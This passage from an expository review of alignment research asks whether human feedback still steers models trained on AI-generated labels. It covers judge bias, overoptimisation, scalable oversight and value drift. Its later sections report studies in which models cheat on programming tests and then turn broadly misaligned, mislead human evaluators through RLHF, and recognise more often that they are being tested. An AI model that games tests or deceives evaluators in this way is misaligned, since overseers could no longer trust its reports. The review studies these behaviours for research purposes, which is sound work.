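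Preferences can also pass between models through training data. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of a smaller "student" model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against one another. The researchers measured favouritism by comparing a student's win rate when its own teacher judged with its win rate when the other student's teacher judged. If every student won 60% of the time with its own teacher judging and 40% with the other teacher judging, the leakage score would be 20%.

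| Teachers and judges | Score with Mistral-7B students | Score with Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The scores rose with the share of synthetic data in the students' training, and the effect was strongest on subjective questions. The effect also appeared when the judge was only related to the teacher, for example because one had been trained on the other's output. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research that found judges favouring their own model family even when they graded by rubric.

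The near-zero leakage scores for GPT-4o and Llama don't rule out bias, because the score measures disagreement between two judges and would also be zero if both had the same strong bias. Using judges from different companies for labelling and scoring, as Banerjee and colleagues did, reduces leakage but doesn't remove any bias that all the judges share.

### When a model grades itself

The closest possible relation between judge and student is for a model to reward itself. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a loop in which the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability the current model gives it. If each round solves the RLHF objective exactly and starts from the latest model, putting this reward into the solution gives

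new probability of y ∝ (old probability of y)^(1 + 1/β)

With β at 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them. Suppose a model gives answer A 55% of the time and answer B 45% of the time. After one round it gives A 60% of the time, and after five rounds 99.8%.

Rewarding a model for answers it already considers probable helps if the model is usually right, as it may be in arithmetic, because repeated training removes its occasional mistakes. But if the model slightly favours answer A and people prefer answer B, the same process makes the model nearly certain of A. This self-reward also moves the model faster than selection by users with a fixed preference, because their choices add the same amount to A's log-odds in each generation, while self-reward doubles them in every round. Self-reward also favours short answers, whether or not people do, because every extra token lowers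 an answer's total probability.

People influence such a loop only through the model it starts from. Once the loop is running, it receives no human feedback, so people cannot steer it. This calculation describes the purest form of self-reward. A model that grades its answers against written criteria could behave differently, because people can also influence it through the criteria.

### Pushing a learned reward too far

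Even when a reward model is trained on honest human labels, optimising an AI system too strongly for the reward model's score can produce unusual answers that the reward model overrates. The score then keeps rising while the answers get worse, which is called overoptimisation.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They let a large reward model stand in for people, used its choices to train smaller reward models, and then optimised answers against those. When they simply picked the best-scoring of many answers, the true score followed

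true improvement = d × (a − b × d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants fitted to the results. The true score is highest at d = a/(2b), and at twice that distance the whole improvement is gone. More preference data and larger reward models put the decline off.

Developers now often repeat the process, collecting new preferences on the improved model's answers and retraining the reward model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulates this, again with a reward model in place of people. Overoptimisation shrank from one round to the next because each new reward model more closely matched the one standing in for people. The gains began to level off after three rounds, and the problem never disappeared. Restarting from the original language model in every round was the most robust approach, but it limited how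 far training could go.

This is encouraging as long as people supply the new labels. If a biased AI judge supplies them, each round brings the reward model closer to the judge's preferences rather than to people's. New labels from the same judge can correct the reward model's own mistakes, but not those it learned from the judge.

### Errors that more labels cannot remove

AI labels are so cheap that developers may hope to make up for their faults with quantity. That works for random errors only. Suppose people prefer a short answer, A, to a long one, B, in 60% of comparisons, while an AI judge with a taste for length prefers A in only 45%:

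| Labels | Average share preferring A | Typical random error | Average distance from people's 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 from the AI judge | 45% | 5 points | 15 points |
| 10,000 from the AI judge | 45% | 0.5 points | 15 points |
| 1,000,000 from the AI judge | 45% | 0.05 points | 15 points |
| 100 from people | 60% | 5 points | 0 points |

In this example, a million AI labels measure the AI labeller's preferences very precisely, but 100 human labels are a better guide to what people want. Strong optimisation makes the error much larger. If the starting model gives both answers equally often and β is 0.1, training on the human labels would make it give A about 98% of the time, while training on the AI labels would make it give A about 12% of the time.

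Pooling the labels barely helps. With 400 human labels and 10,000 AI labels, the average is 45.6%, because the AI labels far outnumber the human ones. This may partly explain why Banerjee and colleagues gained nothing from mixing.

A better method uses the human labels to measure the judge's bias. The AI judge also labels the 400 pairs that people have labelled. It prefers A in about 180 of them and people do in 240, so the judge is 15 points too low, and adding 15 points to its average on the large set gives the right answer. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply this idea to the loss, the quantity that preference training minimises:

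corrected loss = AI loss on the large set − (AI loss on the human-labelled pairs − human loss on the same pairs)

They also give more weight to human-labelled pairs that resemble the large set. Up to constants, and if those weights are accurate, they prove that the trained model falls short of the ideal by at most about

√(1/N) + √(ν/n)

where N is the number of AI labels, n the number of human labels, and ν the rate at which the judge disagrees with people. Once N is large, only the second term matters. Halving the disagreement then helps as much as doubling the number of human labels.

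In the example, the error depends heavily on ν. If the judge disagrees with people on 25% of pairs, the corrected average has a typical random error of 2.4 points, about the same as the 400 human labels alone would give. Weighting the two sources optimally would make them worth about 560 human labels. If the judge disagrees on only 10% of pairs and errs four times as often in B's favour as in A's, the error falls to 1.6 points, which would otherwise take about 1,000 human labels. Without human guidance, Liu and colleagues' AI judges disagreed with the human labels on 25% of objective pairs and 37% of subjective ones. Correction therefore works best when combined with the kind of guidance Liu and colleagues used.

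Xia and colleagues tested the correction on small models. They had true labels for 20% of the pairs and faulty ones for the rest, and measured how often the trained model's answer beat a reference answer:

| Task and source of faulty labels | Pooled labels | Corrected | All labels true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 40% of labels flipped at random | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue, 40% of labels flipped at random | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
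| Dialogue, labels from a weak AI judge | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

The correction recovered most of the loss, but random flips are an easy case because they weaken a preference without reversing it. They would turn a 73% majority for A into a 55% majority, whereas a shared bias toward length can turn it into a minority. The weak AI judge made more realistic errors, but in that experiment a stronger AI model both provided the "true" labels and scored the results. None of the experiments used labels from real people to correct a real AI judge.

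The correction also covers only biases that appear in the human sample. If a judge is wrong mainly about medical advice and the 400 human-labelled pairs include no medical questions, the measured bias will not include those errors.

### Changing the labels people gave

As with a written rule, the direct way to test whether a small human input controls a large training set is to change that input and retrain. Liu and colleagues varied how much human guidance their system received, but not what the guidance asked for.

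Their system would suit such an experiment. The researchers could take human-labelled pairs in which both answers are correct but differ in length, and flip enough labels to raise the share favouring the shorter answer from 40% to 60%. They would then repeat the automatic labelling, filtering and training with everything else unchanged. In a control run, they would reverse the same number of labels at random, to separate the effect of a new preference from that of noisier data.

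Developers should measure how much of a change in the human labels remains after each step. If a 20-point change in the human labels moved the AI labels by only 8 points, the AI judges would have transmitted 40% of it. The filter could lose more, because a pair passes only if both the human-trained reward model and another model agree on it. Human labels can therefore keep a pair out but can't get one in on their own. A preference that the AI judges don't share might hardly reach the final data, even if every annotator held it.

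The researchers would also have to test human preferences that conflict with the AI judges' ratings. If people and AI judges both rate clear answers highly, the finished model will give clear answers whether or not the human labels had any effect. Repeating the experiment with 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 human labels would show how many it takes to outweigh the AI labels, and whether any affordable number is enough.

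## Whether human judgement stays independent and good enough

Human labels can correct an AI judge only if they contain something the judge doesn't already reflect. If people come to prefer whatever models produce, or let a chatbot choose for them, their labels mostly repeat the model's preferences. People who judge for themselves may still miss a flaw, and then the preference data won't reflect their dislike of it. In either case, a company could pay for many human labels and gain little control over what its model learns.

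### When people come to like what the model makes

The earlier results on selection assumed that users keep the same preferences while the model changes. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* drops this assumption. Users still pick from the model's samples and the next model trains on their picks, but after each round their preferences move a little towards what the new model produces:

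new preference = (1 − b) × old preference + b × average output of the new model

Here b is the speed at which people adapt. Preferences and outputs are lists of features, such as how much an image looks like an aeroplane. The reward for an output ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how well its features match the preference. The sharpness τ sets how strongly rewards affect people's choices.

If the models train only on users' picks, the system can settle on any single output, provided no other output has the same features. The model then produces only that output, which is also all that users want. The paper proves that this happens if the output starts with a large enough lead in both what the model produces and what users prefer. Users would be satisfied at the end, but they would have been just as satisfied with a different output if it had started with that lead.

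Enough reference data leads to a single outcome from every start. The paper proves this when

η × (L_p + 2L_w) < 1, with L_p = 2e^(2τ) × (2 + e^(2τ)) and L_w = 2τ × e^(4τ)

where η is the share of users' picks in the training data. With τ at 1, L_p is about 139 and L_w about 109, so more than 99.7% of the data must be reference data. (A simpler condition, η × L_p < 1, covers only fixed preferences and requires 99.3%.) With τ at 5, the value in the main experiments, the condition allows fewer than one synthetic example in ten billion.

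This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and a case with two answers shows how much stricter it is than it needs to be. Suppose A and B have no features in common, the reference data contains both equally, and users choose from many samples. A direct calculation then gives a single outcome whenever

η × (1 + τ/2) < 1

which requires a third of the data to be reference data when τ is 1, and about 71% when τ is 5.

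Even the looser condition changes the earlier conclusion about small amounts of reference data. When preferences were fixed, 1% reference data was enough to let users change their minds, because some copies of B always remained. With drifting preferences and τ at 1, the same amount leaves two stable outcomes. If A starts ahead, it settles at 99.2% and users prefer it by a reward gap of almost 1. If B starts ahead, the same happens with A and B swapped. Users who have settled on A still occasionally see B, but they no longer want it. A sudden, strong change of mind could still tip the system towards B, but exposure to A would reverse a slight one.

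The experiments used CIFAR-10 images and simulated users. When those users initially preferred aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds, and when they initially preferred cats, cats came to dominate. With 90% real images in every round, the ten classes stayed nearly balanced whichever class users preferred at first, although the proven condition was far from met. The results were similar for GPT-2 on AG News, a collection of news articles on four topics. When users preferred sports, sports articles made up over 90% of its output by the tenth round. GPT-2 also reproduced the mix of topics in its training data poorly, with uneven output even when it trained only on balanced real articles.

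These runs provide limited evidence about changing preferences. The adaptation speed was 0.01, so 20 rounds could move the users at most 18% of the way towards the model's output, and the experiments mostly show the effect of a nearly fixed preference. When the researchers raised the speed to 0.3, users' preferences spread out at first, which slowed the aeroplanes' takeover but did not prevent it.

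The choice of reference data mattered as well as the amount. The researchers wanted each of four image classes to stay at or above 8% of the output. A training mix with 50% evenly balanced real images missed this target for all four. A mix with only 33% real images, mostly from those four classes, met it but cost about 7% more, because the researchers had priced those images as harder to collect. Developers who want to keep a minority view available would likewise do better to collect text expressing that view than to collect more human text in general.

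### Do real users converge?

How quickly real people adapt is an empirical question. The paper cites experiments in which AI writing assistants with a built-in bias shifted users' opinions on the topic they were writing about, and others in which AI help made different people's work more alike.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, argue that such influence can fix false beliefs in a whole population. In their model, people estimate some unknown quantity from their own noisy observations. An AI system learns from everyone's beliefs and reports a combined estimate, which people treat as independent evidence. But the estimate already includes their own beliefs, so they count those twice, and the AI system then learns from the result. With N − 1 people, Qiu and colleagues prove that the group fails to reach the truth if

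(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

where λ₁ is how much weight the AI system gives each person's belief and λ₂ is how much weight people give the AI system's. If the product is 1.1, the weight of an early observation grows by about 10% each time it goes round the loop, so new evidence never catches up with early errors. If the product is 0.9, the echoes die away and the group finds the truth. For 100 people, weights just over 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold.

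That may be harder than it looks. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each individual less weight as a group grows, which would keep the product down. Their model also leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI system learns from sources other than people. Verifiable rewards are one such source, although they can't settle questions of value.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 agents that consulted a central authority, using the same small OpenAI model for the agents and the authority. On all four contested questions, the agents converged on an extreme position. This shows how one language model behaves when told to trust an authority, and people may well be harder to persuade.

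Qiu and colleagues' real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a record of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. They measured how varied the moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages were in each period. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend turned downward each of the three times a new model version replaced an old one, as the hypothesis predicts. When they followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six of their measures showed a decline after updates, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

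Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence, which seems right. A new version might refuse certain questions or handle programming better, and users would then write about different things without changing their beliefs. The data also can't show that the new versions had learned from users' earlier messages, which is the other half of the loop. The researchers suggest a better test, in which a browser extension alters chatbot answers for randomly chosen users.

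### Annotators who ask a chatbot

If a worker lets a chatbot choose a label, the worker's own preferences have no influence on it. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarise research abstracts. They used keystroke data and a text classifier to estimate that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. Language models summarise well, so the workers had an unusually strong temptation to use one.

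Newer measurements of AI use vary widely by platform. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on two platforms in the summer of 2025, with about 50 people on each. They suspected AI-written answers from under 10% of participants on Prolific, a platform for research studies, and from over 80% on Mechanical Turk. They suspected none in a separate Prolific group that they had asked not to use AI. They inferred AI use from signs such as pasted text and could not confirm it.

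*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) observed AI use more directly, by matching the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used it at least weekly to 712,930 of their submissions. About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but it had contributed to only 1% of submissions, and that share did not rise over more than three years. The true figure could be higher, because most of these workers also used other AI services whose records the researchers did not have.

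The 1% figure is reassuring about current AI use on Prolific, but less so about the platform's safeguards. Over half of the assisted submissions used ChatGPT for attitudes, preferences or other personal responses, which are what preference labelling is meant to collect. Researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions for payment, including all 60 where the instructions had clearly banned AI. About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers. Prolific's detector checks only free text, so it wouldn't check preference labels, which are also choices. Assistance was also more common on longer and better-paid tasks, and carefully comparing two long answers tends to be that kind of task.

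How much this matters depends on the share of copied labels. In the earlier example, people preferred a short answer to a long one in 60% of comparisons and an AI judge did so in 45%. With the same model and β again at 0.1, copying has these effects:

| Share of "human" labels copied from the AI judge | Measured preference for the short answer | How often the trained model gives it |
|---|---|---|
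| 1% | 59.9% | 98% |
| 40% | 54% | 83% |
| 80% | 48% | 31% |

Copying also hides the problem from a developer who uses human labels to measure an AI judge's bias. If 40% of those labels are copied from that judge, a 15-point bias will look like 9 points.

### Persuasion while the label is being made

Annotators who use no AI tools still read what the model writes, and the model may be better at convincing them than any person would be. The UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford compared AI and human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released June 2026). Participants rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale, then discussed it in writing with an AI system or a human persuader. The human persuaders included champion debaters, who had chosen the topics and could earn cash bonuses. AI systems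 moved participants 4.6 points further than the debaters did. After the debaters had practised against the AI system that beat them, the gap was still 4.1 points.

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from making more claims. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited one system to human message lengths and typing speeds, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. People also barely noticed when more of the claims were false. The correlation between the share of false claims and people's sense that their partner had made things up was only 0.05.

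In a follow-up 5 to 10 months later, the AI systems' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is somewhat reassuring about lasting independence, at least after a single conversation. The fading doesn't help with labelling, because annotators record their choice right after reading, when the effect is strongest. The study instructed its AI systems to persuade people on political topics, so the results may not carry over to annotators who compare answers about code or medicine. However, training on human approval rewards whatever makes an answer convincing.

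*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reported that, in question answering and programming, an imperfect training reward taught models to persuade evaluators even when the answers were wrong. The researchers then repeated the training with a perfect reward, given only for a correct answer or a program that passed every test. The models became more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. In question answering, the models had no incentive to explain themselves well, so evaluators often marked correct answers as "unsure". The evaluators were evidently responding to the explanation at least as much as to the answer.

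Strong optimisation magnifies human judges' errors just as it magnifies an AI judge's bias. If β is 0.1 and the model starts out right half the time, training on judges who are right 55% of the time produces a model that is right 88% of the time. If a persuasive style lowers the judges' accuracy to 45%, the model is right 12% of the time.

### Supervising a stronger system

Scalable oversight is the study of how people or weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) treats it as a game between an overseer and the system it supervises, and gives each an Elo score, as in chess. Under the usual Elo formula, a player who is 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time. A player's score in a game rises with its general capability, except where it is too weak to play or already about as good as the game allows. Engels fitted this pattern to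 four games, including debate and finding hidden backdoors in code. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises the results as showing that debate gave the overseer the best chance of winning at a given gap between the two, but that the chance fell in every game as the supervised system grew stronger.

One response is to supervise in steps, with each trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one that then becomes the next overseer. Suppose the rules of a game give the overseer an advantage worth 400 points, and the system to be supervised is 800 points stronger. Direct supervision works 9% of the time. A chain of two 400-point steps works 25% of the time, four 200-point steps 33%, and eight 100-point steps 27%. Even the best of these chains fails two times in three. Each smaller step is more likely to succeed, but a single failure breaks the chain, so adding more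 steps eventually lowers the overall success rate.

Debate has also had some success with human judges. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers and try to expose each other's errors, which is meant to let the judge follow an argument they could not have produced. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recorded what judges believed beforehand, so that existing knowledge would not count as a benefit of the debate. People's accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. Their accuracy on related topics rose from 51% to 58%, which the paper reports as the benefit carrying over, but that rise could easily be chance. Results for weaker AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85% to 79%, which was not a statistically significant change. Replacing human judges with cheap AI ones may therefore lose the benefit.

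### What AI assistance adds and what it hides

The simplest way to help people judge is to give them an AI assistant. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) found that people who could chat with an unreliable assistant did substantially better than either the assistant alone or people without help. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a similar result for the legal task of checking whether a case meets the requirements for a ruling against someone who never responded to a lawsuit. People working alone did worse than the assistant on every requirement. With its help, they caught most of its mistakes and did better than the assistant alone on most requirements.

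Other experiments give a less favourable picture of what happens when the assistant is wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence, where human judgement should be most useful. The model's suggestions raised people's accuracy by 17 points when the model was right and made no significant difference when it was wrong. People adopted 77% of the correct suggestions and 61% of the incorrect ones. If half the suggestions were correct, only 56% of the accepted ones would be correct, so a developer would learn very little from people's approval.

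AI help can also make human raters less accurate. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), when an AI model was wrong, raters who saw its evidence, reasoning and judgements had less than half unaided raters' odds of choosing the correct label. For example, a rater who would have been right 70% of the time alone would be right about 52% of the time with this help. When raters didn't see the model's judgements, the drop was smaller and could have been due to chance, which suggests showing raters evidence and leaving the judgement to them.

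The two sets of results are compatible, because average accuracy can rise while people get worse at catching the assistant's errors. Suppose the assistant is right on 90% of tasks, and people working alone are right on 70%, both where the assistant is right and where it is wrong. With its help, they reach 95% where it is right and 52% where it is wrong. Their overall accuracy rises from 70% to 91%, which a company would reasonably call a success, but their accuracy on the tasks the assistant gets wrong has fallen from 70% to about half. If the labels are meant to steer the assistant or a model like it, those tasks are the ones that matter, because on the rest people only confirm what it would have said anyway.

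Giving human judges AI assistance is a good choice when the aim is accurate labels and the assistant's errors are rare and harmless, but a poor one when the aim is to find out where the assistant is wrong. Developers can partly serve both aims by having people judge a random share of cases before they see any AI advice.

### Signs that judgement is slipping

Ordinary labelling records make a drift in preferences hard to detect. If annotators relabel old comparisons and choose differently, they may have adapted to the model or learned something. Developers could separate the two by randomly assigning annotators to work with one of two models for several months, then asking both groups to judge the same answers without knowing their source. If each group's preferences had shifted towards its own model's style, the difference between the groups' judgements would measure how much independence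 they had lost. It would also give a first estimate of b, which the theory requires and no one seems to have measured for annotators.

A company could detect labels copied from a chatbot by having some annotators work under supervision without access to one. If the unsupervised annotators agreed with a popular AI model noticeably more often than the supervised ones did, especially on matters of taste, they would probably be consulting it. Unlike text detectors, this check works on simple choices.

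Measuring judges' competence takes two numbers, but developers often report only one. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) distinguishes following good advice from resisting bad advice, and notes that some studies measure only the combined accuracy of person and machine. As the example above shows, combined accuracy can rise by 21 points while resistance to bad advice falls by 18. It is better to measure how often judges approve correct answers and how often they approve incorrect ones, and to track both rates through training. If approval of incorrect answers rises, the model is learning to convince its judges even when it is wrong.

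The incorrect answers in such a test should come from the model being trained, because errors that a developer plants are probably easier to spot than errors that remain after the model has been trained to win human approval. Someone also has to know which answers are wrong. If no one can tell at the time, developers could save the judgements and score them once the outcome is known, such as when a forecast comes due or repaired software fails. But by then the model would already have learned from those judgements.

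## Whether values given by people survive later training and reach successor models

Careful human judgement shapes a finished AI system only if its effects survive later training. Developers usually keep training a model after people have judged its answers, often to teach it mathematics or programming, and then use the finished model to write training data for its successor. The values people instilled could fade during the later training or fail to pass to the successor, and values nobody chose could take their place.

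### When a model picks up its opinions

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the opinions that language models express during training. They started from prompts that people in 75 countries had written for chatbots and selected 50 questions on each of 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. At regular points in training, each model answered all 550 questions five times, and GPT-4o rated every answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Two of the researchers checked 100 ratings and agreed with 92%.

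The models were pretrained versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning quickly changed the opinions they expressed. Fine-tuning the smallest Llama model on WildChat, a record of real ChatGPT conversations, raised its probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38. That probability was close to its peak after only 9% of the training. Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca, a set of model-written instruction-following exercises, raised the probability of a neutral answer by just 0.01 and that of a supportive answer by 0.15.

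Nobody seems to have chosen these opinions, since developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them views on immigration. Of the WildChat examples that Bhatia and colleagues sampled, 72.3% were neutral, probably because GPT-3.5 had written many of the answers and tended to avoid taking sides. In Alpaca, 67% were supportive. The new models apparently learned the tendencies of the models that wrote their training data. This is a problem for human steering because supervised fine-tuning is also the stage where model-written answers have largely replaced human ones.

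Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference training, the next stage, causes "minimal to no value drift" with standard datasets. Their figures for one such dataset, UltraFeedback, are less clear-cut. They compared three algorithms: PPO, which is widely used for RLHF with a reward model; DPO, the direct method of Rafailov and colleagues; and SimPO, a variant of DPO that doesn't use the starting model as a reference. The table shows the change in the probability of each stance.

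| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | Support +0.05, neutral −0.05, oppose +0.01 | Support +0.07, neutral −0.13, oppose +0.06 | Support +0.11, neutral −0.10, oppose 0.00 |
| Immigration | Support +0.11, neutral −0.10, oppose 0.00 | Support +0.02, neutral −0.12, oppose +0.10 | Support +0.18, neutral −0.17, oppose −0.01 |
| Climate change | Support +0.20, neutral −0.18, oppose −0.01 | Support +0.01, neutral −0.10, oppose +0.10 | Support +0.27, neutral −0.24, oppose −0.03 |

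A shift of 0.27 is too large to call minimal, since it is about 70% of the largest fine-tuning shift above and well over the 0.15 that Alpaca produced, although the topics differ. In eight of the nine cases, at least one stance moved by 0.10 or more.

On climate change, the same preference data made the model more supportive under SimPO and more opposed under DPO, so the choice of algorithm must have mattered, unless the shifts were partly chance. UltraFeedback's preferences came from an AI model, so even a large, consistent shift would not have shown people's values taking effect.

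The effect was probably weak because the preferred and rejected answers usually took the same stance and differed in length, tone or style. A comparison between two neutral answers gives a reward model no information about whether people want neutrality. To test the effect of contrasting stances, Bhatia and colleagues had a Qwen model write one supportive and one opposed answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They trained one model with the supportive answers marked as better and another with the labels reversed.

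Only the feedback changed, so this is close to an ideal test of steering. With PPO, support for immigration barely changed, by 0.00 with one set of labels and by −0.02 with the other. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty for moving away from the starting model, and a weaker penalty allowed larger shifts. With DPO, support rose by 0.53 when the labels favoured it. When they favoured opposition, the reported shift was 0.46, although opposition did not become the model's main stance. People can evidently still change a model's opinions after fine-tuning, but they have to compare answers that express different opinions and use a training method that lets the model move away from its starting point.

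Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, a 2026 post that Bhatia and colleagues cite, suggests that the pattern extends to safety. The company's researchers applied only supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared them with the production versions, which had also gone through reinforcement learning. The scores were very similar for choices in ethical dilemmas, unsafe answers, needless refusals and cheating on a programming task.

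Google DeepMind warns that this may not hold for other companies' models or for later versions of Gemini. The comparison also shows only that the later training didn't change these properties, possibly because nothing in that training would have changed them.

### The pull of pretraining

Values set by fine-tuning can be easy to undo. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that aligned models tend to revert to their pretrained behaviour, a tendency they call elasticity. They consider a model elastic if a dataset much smaller than the one used to align it can reverse the alignment.

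Their argument treats a language model as a way of compressing text. A token that the model considers likely takes few bits to store: one bit if its probability is 50%, and 3.3 bits if it is 10%. Better prediction therefore means better compression, and the compressed length of a dataset measures how well the model fits it. Suppose that a model fits a huge pretraining set and a small alignment set, and that a little new data then disturbs it. Ji and colleagues derive that, roughly,

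size of the pretraining set × fit lost on it = size of the alignment set × fit lost on it

If the pretraining set is 10,000 times as large as the alignment set, the model's fit to the alignment set falls about 10,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining set. Ji and colleagues compare this to pulling two springs joined end to end, which stretches the weaker one much further.

The result makes sense because a model fitted to both sets ends up very near the best fit for the larger one, the pretraining set. Near the best fit, a small change to the model hardly affects how well it fits the data. The model is farther from the best fit for the alignment set, so the same change has more effect on how well it fits that set.

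However, the theorem assumes that the model fits all the data at once, in proportion to the amount of each kind. If this were literally true, alignment would not work in the first place. Suppose refusals make up 10% of the relevant answers in the pretraining text and all of the answers in an alignment set one ten-thousandth as large. The joint fit would refuse 10.01% of the time, whereas aligned models refuse most clearly harmful requests. Alignment data has much more influence than its size suggests because developers train on it last and it uses a conversational format that is rare in web text.

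The same paper's experiments show the predicted pattern. Under further fine-tuning, performance fell quickly at first, then much more slowly once the model was near its pretrained behaviour. The effect was stronger in larger models and in those pretrained on more data.

A later test by Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, suggests that the content of the new data matters as well as its amount. They fine-tuned two aligned models on harmless examples from Dolly, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers. Each run used 3,000 examples, which the researchers chose by gradient, a measure of how strongly an example would change the model's parameters. They then measured how often attempts to get harmful answers succeeded:

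| Fine-tuning examples | Successful attacks, Qwen-2.5-7B | Successful attacks, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Moderate gradient | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Chosen at random | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Highest gradient | 18.4% | 15.1% |

Attacks succeeded about three times as often after training on the highest-gradient examples as after training on the moderate-gradient ones. The amount of data doesn't explain the difference, because it was the same in every run. Many of the high-gradient examples asked for a short answer where the aligned model would have written a long one. These had nothing to do with safety, and a person checking them for dangerous content would have approved them all.

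Bach and colleagues interpret the damage as a return to pretrained behaviour, but the evidence for this is mixed. After training on the highest-gradient examples, Qwen was closer to its pretrained version (KL divergence 0.14) than to its aligned one (0.25). Llama was still much closer to its aligned version (0.14) than to its pretrained one (0.51), but attacks on it succeeded almost five times as often as before. A model can apparently lose much of its safety training without returning to its pretrained behaviour.

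If pretraining does influence the values a model ends up with, people could put the values they want into the pretraining text, as Tice and colleagues did with their documents about aligned AI.

### What training for capability does

Reinforcement learning on mathematics or programming can change behaviour that its designers did not intend to change. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness, the rate at which a model recognises that it is being tested, rose from 2% to 20.6% during capability training. This makes it harder to tell whether a value has survived, because the model may display it only when it suspects it is being tested.

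The Gemini comparison seems to contradict this, since the models with fine-tuning alone recognised tests about as often as the production models. This may be because the fine-tuning examples came from earlier models that had already gone through reinforcement learning. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, a follow-up post, notes that a behaviour is easier to pass on to later models once one model has acquired it, for example through reinforcement learning. A new model may therefore pick up effects of an older model's reinforcement learning during fine-tuning, before any reinforcement learning of its own.

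More seriously, a model that learns to cheat may get worse in other ways too. In November 2025 Anthropic published a study in which a model learned to exploit the tests in programming environments from its production training. The model then became misaligned in situations that had nothing to do with programming. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) also reports that misalignment rose clearly when models began to cheat, with no such rise in runs where they never learned to cheat.

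One explanation is that the model learns more than how to cheat. If it cheats on a task whose designers clearly wanted an honest solution, training rewards it for disregarding what people want, and it may then do the same in other situations. This suggests an odd remedy called inoculation prompting, which *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes as changing the training prompts so that they explicitly justify the unwanted behaviour. If developers have told the model that cheating is fine, it is following instructions when it cheats rather than disregarding what they want.

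The remedy worked well in the available tests. The inoculated models in *Shallow Beliefs* cheated but scored much like models that had never learned to cheat. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models had to write an arithmetic expression in one file and could cheat by altering the file that tested it. With an inoculating line in the prompt, they cheated in nearly every training attempt. When the researchers removed the line after training, the models almost never cheated.

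The reward and the cheating are the same with and without inoculation, so a sentence written by a person can greatly change what a model learns. But developers have to know in advance what kind of cheating to mention. The model has also learned to cheat very well, and something in ordinary use that resembles the training prompt might bring the cheating back.

*Shallow Beliefs* also tested a less direct version, using synthetic documents to teach a model that cheating on rewards is compatible with being aligned. The model adopted this belief and kept expressing it in debates and under hostile questioning, but the documents did not inoculate it against misalignment. A model's stated beliefs about its values are therefore weak evidence of how later training will affect those values.

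Cheating may not usually have these wider effects. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, a model trained only by reinforcement learning learned to cheat and sometimes found new ways to do so in unfamiliar environments, but it did not become more broadly misaligned. Anthropic's study had also used synthetic documents about ways to cheat, which may have helped its model connect its own cheating with the idea of a badly behaved AI. If so, the documents a model was trained on could determine how much damage a faulty test does.

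### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

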